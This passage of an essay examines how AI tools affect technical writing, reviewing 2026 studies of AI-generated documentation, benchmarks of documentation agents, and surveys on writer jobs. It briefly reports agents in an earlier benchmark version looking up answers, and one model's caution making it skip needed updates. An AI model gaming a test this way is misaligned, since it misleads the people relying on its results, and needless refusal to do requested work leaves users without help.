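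These are the writers' own accounts, mostly from companies that invest in documentation. Some engineers would probably describe the process less flatteringly.

### Drafting reference text

AI can already match what developers write when the code contains all the facts. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several tools that describe code, most of them running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The tools described the code of 12 software projects. Two other LLMs then answered questions about the projects using excerpts from either the generated text or the developers' own comments and files.

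In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to name the files that make a feature work. It scored 32 out of 100 without documentation, 68 with documentation written by the developers, and 71 with documentation generated by RepoAgent, the best tool. With DeepWiki, a tool that writes broader summaries, it scored 57. RepoAgent did best because it describes each piece of code together with the other code that depends on it.

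Wang and colleagues also gave the documentation to an AI agent that repairs software. It fixed 25 of 57 known bugs without documentation and 30 with RepoAgent's. The researchers report this as a 20% improvement, but a difference of five bugs is weak evidence. All these tests used machines as readers, so they show that the generated text contained the facts but provide little evidence of whether a person would find it clear.

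### Drafting guides

Guides are harder for AI. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 292 real cases from open-source software projects. The agent received the project as it stood before a change, along with either the new code or a user's complaint about a gap in the documentation. It then had to edit the documentation or decide that no edit was needed. The right answer was an edit in 205 cases and no edit in the other 87.

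For each case, the researchers drew up a list of requirements, such as stating which of two conflicting settings takes precedence. An LLM marked each requirement as met or not, and agreed with human judgement on 94% of the 330 requirements people also checked. An edit with a critical defect, such as a missing step the reader needs, could score no more than 60 out of 100. The table shows the results for 117 cases that the researchers kept private, 82 of which needed an edit.

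| Model | Average score for needed edits | Needed edits without a critical defect | Correctly left alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.1 | 27% | 27 of 35 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 39% | 17 of 35 | 46.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.1 | 23% | 29 of 35 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.6 | 24% | 21 of 35 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 24% | 30 of 35 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.8 | 21% | 20 of 35 | 40.0 |
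| GPT-5.5 | 42.0 | 37% | 10 of 35 | 34.0 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the average score, *D*, and the percentage of cases correctly left alone, *N*:

combined score = 2*DN* ÷ (*D* + *N*)

A low value for either one sharply lowers the result. GPT-5.5 wrote the second-best edits but came last, because it changed 25 of the 35 sets of documentation that needed no change. A company whose writers discard needless edits might still prefer the two GPT models, but somebody has to review each needless edit, maintain it and perhaps pay to translate it.

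GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model for writing edits, produced an edit without a critical defect in only 32 of the 82 cases. In the other 50, a person would have had to correct or write the page. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a percentage of an expert's ability, since an agent would need to meet every requirement to score 100.

In a separate audit of 1,267 edits by AI agents, only 6.1% contained invented content, but 45.5% left the reader unable to finish the task. In about a third, the agent had not found the decisive evidence and had filled the gap with a plausible assumption. Most of these failures come from poor investigation, so better prose would not fix them.

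The test probably understates what agents can do at work. The agents had nobody to ask and no internet access, which Liu and colleagues cut off because agents in an earlier version had looked up the answers. Stronger models have come out since. But the test was easier in one respect, because every project already had documentation and no agent had to write a manual from scratch. Liu works for Promptless, which sells an AI tool for documentation, so the results could help its marketing whether the agents did well or badly.

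### Testing the steps

AI agents can run code, so they can check some instructions without help. Software such as Doc Detective goes through a documented procedure and reports the steps that fail. Several of the writers in *A Second Set of Eyes* said they tested their documentation extensively, for example by making test calls, and most mentioned adding automatic checks to the review process.

AI agents do not necessarily check code against its documentation unless somebody sets them up to do so. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 recorded sessions of AI agents writing software and found no case in which an agent explicitly used the documentation as a standard for checking the code. After reading documentation, agents were also less likely than usual to run a test within their next few actions.

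For now, writers do much of the checking. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (Bhat, Bui and Guo, 2026) reanalysed 17 of the 31 interviews, with writers who used LLMs for instructions. Several of them used the time they saved on drafting to check what the LLM had written. Bhat, Bui and Guo then built an editor that runs code examples inside the draft. In a test, the 16 participants tended to check code as they went, instead of leaving it to the end or skipping it. They also felt more confident in their tutorials, though that does not prove the tutorials had fewer mistakes.

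Running the code cannot reveal every problem with a guide. Thirteen of the 31 writers also described having someone unfamiliar with the page follow it from start to finish, to find steps the writer knows too well to notice. An LLM is a poor substitute for a beginner because it may have information a beginner lacks, or miss things a beginner can see. One writer's LLM flagged a term as unexplained when the page linked to an explanation.

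All this evidence comes from software. To test a pump manual, somebody has to connect the hoses, and a chatbot can't.

### Structuring the documentation and keeping it current

Someone also has to organize a documentation set so that readers can find things, and decide what to leave out. One writer in *A Second Set of Eyes* had a document that suited software engineers and had to cut it to a few lines and some tables for firefighters. DoGBench covers only part of this work. Agents sometimes had to move text or create a page, but they never had to redesign a whole documentation set. In 30.1% of the audited edits, the agent had changed the first suitable page it found and left other pages out of date.

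Agents are more useful when every page needs the same change. According to one writer, they can mark a feature as discontinued wherever it appears.

AI agents may also be adding to the backlog. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 29,669 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that AI agents wrote between December 2024 and August 2025. Of these, 63.2% changed code but no documentation files. The share was 55.2% for new features, which usually need explaining, and 77.5% for internal reorganisation, which often doesn't.

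When an agent changed a file without updating the documentation, the neglect tended to persist. A later change to that file came with a documentation update within 90 days in 24% of cases, compared with 48% when the first change had included documentation. Part of the gap exists because people on some projects care more about documentation, but a gap remained when the researchers compared files within the same project.

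The 63.2% figure does not show that agents are worse than people, because De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable figures for human developers. They also could not see documentation on separate websites or explanations inside the code, so they probably overstate the neglect. Agents may also have skipped the documentation because nobody asked for it. In DoGBench, where the task was to consider the documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 78 of the 82 cases that needed an update. An AI can therefore do well at recognising when a page needs work, provided a company makes that check a step in the process.

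### Answering for errors

An LLM cannot take responsibility for a mistake. The writers in the interviews considered themselves accountable for whatever they published, and one said she checked LLM output for that reason even though she had always found it correct.

Some documentation written by AI agents may get little checking. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) found 119 files that a person had changed after an AI agent did. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing, though a reviewer may have read the text and found nothing to remove. The study also counted 1,478 documentation pull requests from agents and 519 from people, but its dataset contains about five times as many pull requests from agents as from people, so these counts don't show that agents write most documentation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined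 567 pull requests made with the coding agent Claude Code. Of those that projects accepted, 45.1% needed further changes, and documentation was one of the areas where human revision helped most.

Makers of physical products have a legal reason to check their instructions. American courts can find a product defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. EU rules require machinery, including pumps, to come with instructions in an official language of the country where it goes on sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider the instructions for installing, using and maintaining a product when deciding whether it is defective. It also treats software as a product. A pump maker can therefore be liable for an injury caused by a faulty instruction, whether an employee, a translator or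 an AI wrote it.

These rules give manufacturers a reason to pay somebody to check a manual, but that person does not have to be a technical writer. An engineer could check the draft, and often already does. The protection is also weaker in business software, where Canva and Snowflake made their cuts. Under the EU directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property and loss of data that they don't use professionally. A company that loses its customer records after following a wrong command in a manual would usually have to rely on its contract with the software supplier, which commonly limits what the supplier has to pay.

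### How many writers are enough

Practitioners agree that AI now does much of the drafting, but they disagree about how many writers will still have work. *To those who fired or didn't hire tech writers because of AI* (2026), an open letter on the technical writer's blog passo.uno, asks employers to reconsider. It argues that AI makes up details, cannot plan a set of documents or decide what not to document, and leaves employers liable for its mistakes.

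The evidence supports parts of the letter's argument. Agents often assume facts they have not found, and most struggled to leave documentation alone when it needed no change. But Claude Opus 4.8 correctly did nothing in 30 of 35 cases, so it is too strong to say that agents cannot do this. Its caution also led it to miss 17 of the 82 updates that were needed. The letter attributes writers' skill to empathy, which nobody can test. Whether readers can finish the task is a better measure, and agents often fail by that measure too.

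Johnson's view that writers now work in constant exchange with AI is close to the letter's. He estimates that it makes them perhaps 10–20% faster. At that rate, 12 writers' work would still need 10 or 11 people. He also thinks there are about 30% fewer technical writers than before, each supporting more teams. To produce the same amount, those left would have to work about 43% faster (1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43). If both of his figures are right, the difference must be explained by longer hours, engineers doing some of the writing, or less documentation. Both figures are impressions, not measurements, but he does describe working faster and taking on more tasks.

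Employers who keep one or two writers have mostly acted on the opposite view without arguing for it publicly. The argument is that engineers already know the facts, so if AI can turn their notes into readable pages, they no longer need a writer in between. One or two people can set the standards and review the results, much as GitLab's writers do. Some companies already depend on very few people. A writer in *A Second Set of Eyes* admitted to checking a senior colleague's pages only for typos because the colleague knew the product better than she did.

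For two people to do the work of 12, AI or engineers would have to take over 83% of it. Drafting is unlikely to make up that much, since Johnson calls writing a "tiny sliver" of the job. The rest would have to move to engineers, who, according to the writers, treat documentation as a distraction and leave out what seems obvious to them. A company might still accept worse documentation to save money.

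Surveys show more clearly how writers' work has changed than how many writers are left. GitBook's *The State of Docs Report 2026 is live! Here are the highlights* (2026) covers more than 1,100 people who work on documentation. Of these, 76% use AI regularly, up 16 percentage points in a year, and 56% of those users, or about 43% of everyone surveyed, spend less time writing and more time editing. GitBook sells documentation software with AI features, so it benefits if AI appears both popular and in need of skilled users. Its *AI is changing tech writers’ work* (2026) calls cutting technical writers short-sighted.

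The Content Wrangler's *2026 State of AI in Technical Documentation Survey*, run with the company Promptitude, had similar results. Of about 400 respondents, nearly half had more than 21 years' experience, and 78% used AI in production or in continuing experiments. The Content Wrangler says little of this use had become routine, controlled work. Bluestream, another documentation software company, concluded from its own survey that AI was changing the work more than it was reducing headcount. These surveys are poor evidence on headcount because, like the translators' surveys, they miss people who have left the field.

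### Writing for AI agents

The most hopeful argument for technical writers is that AI tools now use their documentation too. Customers ask chatbots how to use a product, and programmers have agents use it for them. The blog passo.uno argues that the instructions companies prepare for AI tools are technical writing "under a new name", and that employers who dismissed their writers dismissed the people who supply those instructions. If so, documentation should become more valuable as more people use AI.

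Experiments support a narrower claim, that agents need people to write down what the code does not show, which is also the part of documentation that takes interviews. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests with a weak model on three software projects. A description of what the code was meant to do raised the model's success from none of three attempts to all three on each project. A description that only restated readable code made no difference. The tests were small, but the result fits the difference between reference text and guides.

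Technical writing for AI agents commonly takes the form of instruction files, which set out project rules for a coding agent to read as it works. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether these files help. One study found higher running costs and no consistent improvement in success, while another, covering 124 pull requests, found that agents finished faster and produced less text. Agents tend to follow the instructions in these files, so an outdated line can mislead them.

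In Gao and Chen's data, instruction files and working notes, many of which agents had written for themselves, made up 60.5% of coding agents' interactions with documentation. Conventional technical documentation made up 10.6%, and reference pages for programming interfaces only 1.3%. The data covered only files stored with the project, not websites that agents visited or what the models had learned in training, so the figures don't show that public help pages are useless to agents. But they suggest that much of the new documentation comes from developers and agents, and that technical writers won't necessarily be the ones to write it.

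So far, writers have gained new duties more than new jobs. In GitBook's survey, 70% of teams consider AI when organising their documentation, and half of respondents named AI and prompt engineering as the top new skill documentation professionals need. Johnson likewise treats writing for machines as something existing writers should learn. Some of the "content engineer" posts Khan describes may be technical writers' old jobs with a different title.

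Writers may also have trouble turning this demand into jobs. In GitBook's survey, 88% of respondents said a product's documentation matters when they buy it, but 57% do not track whether their own documentation brings in customers. A manager deciding whether to keep a writer can see the salary but seldom has a record of the sales that good documentation brings in, whether from people or from their AI agents.
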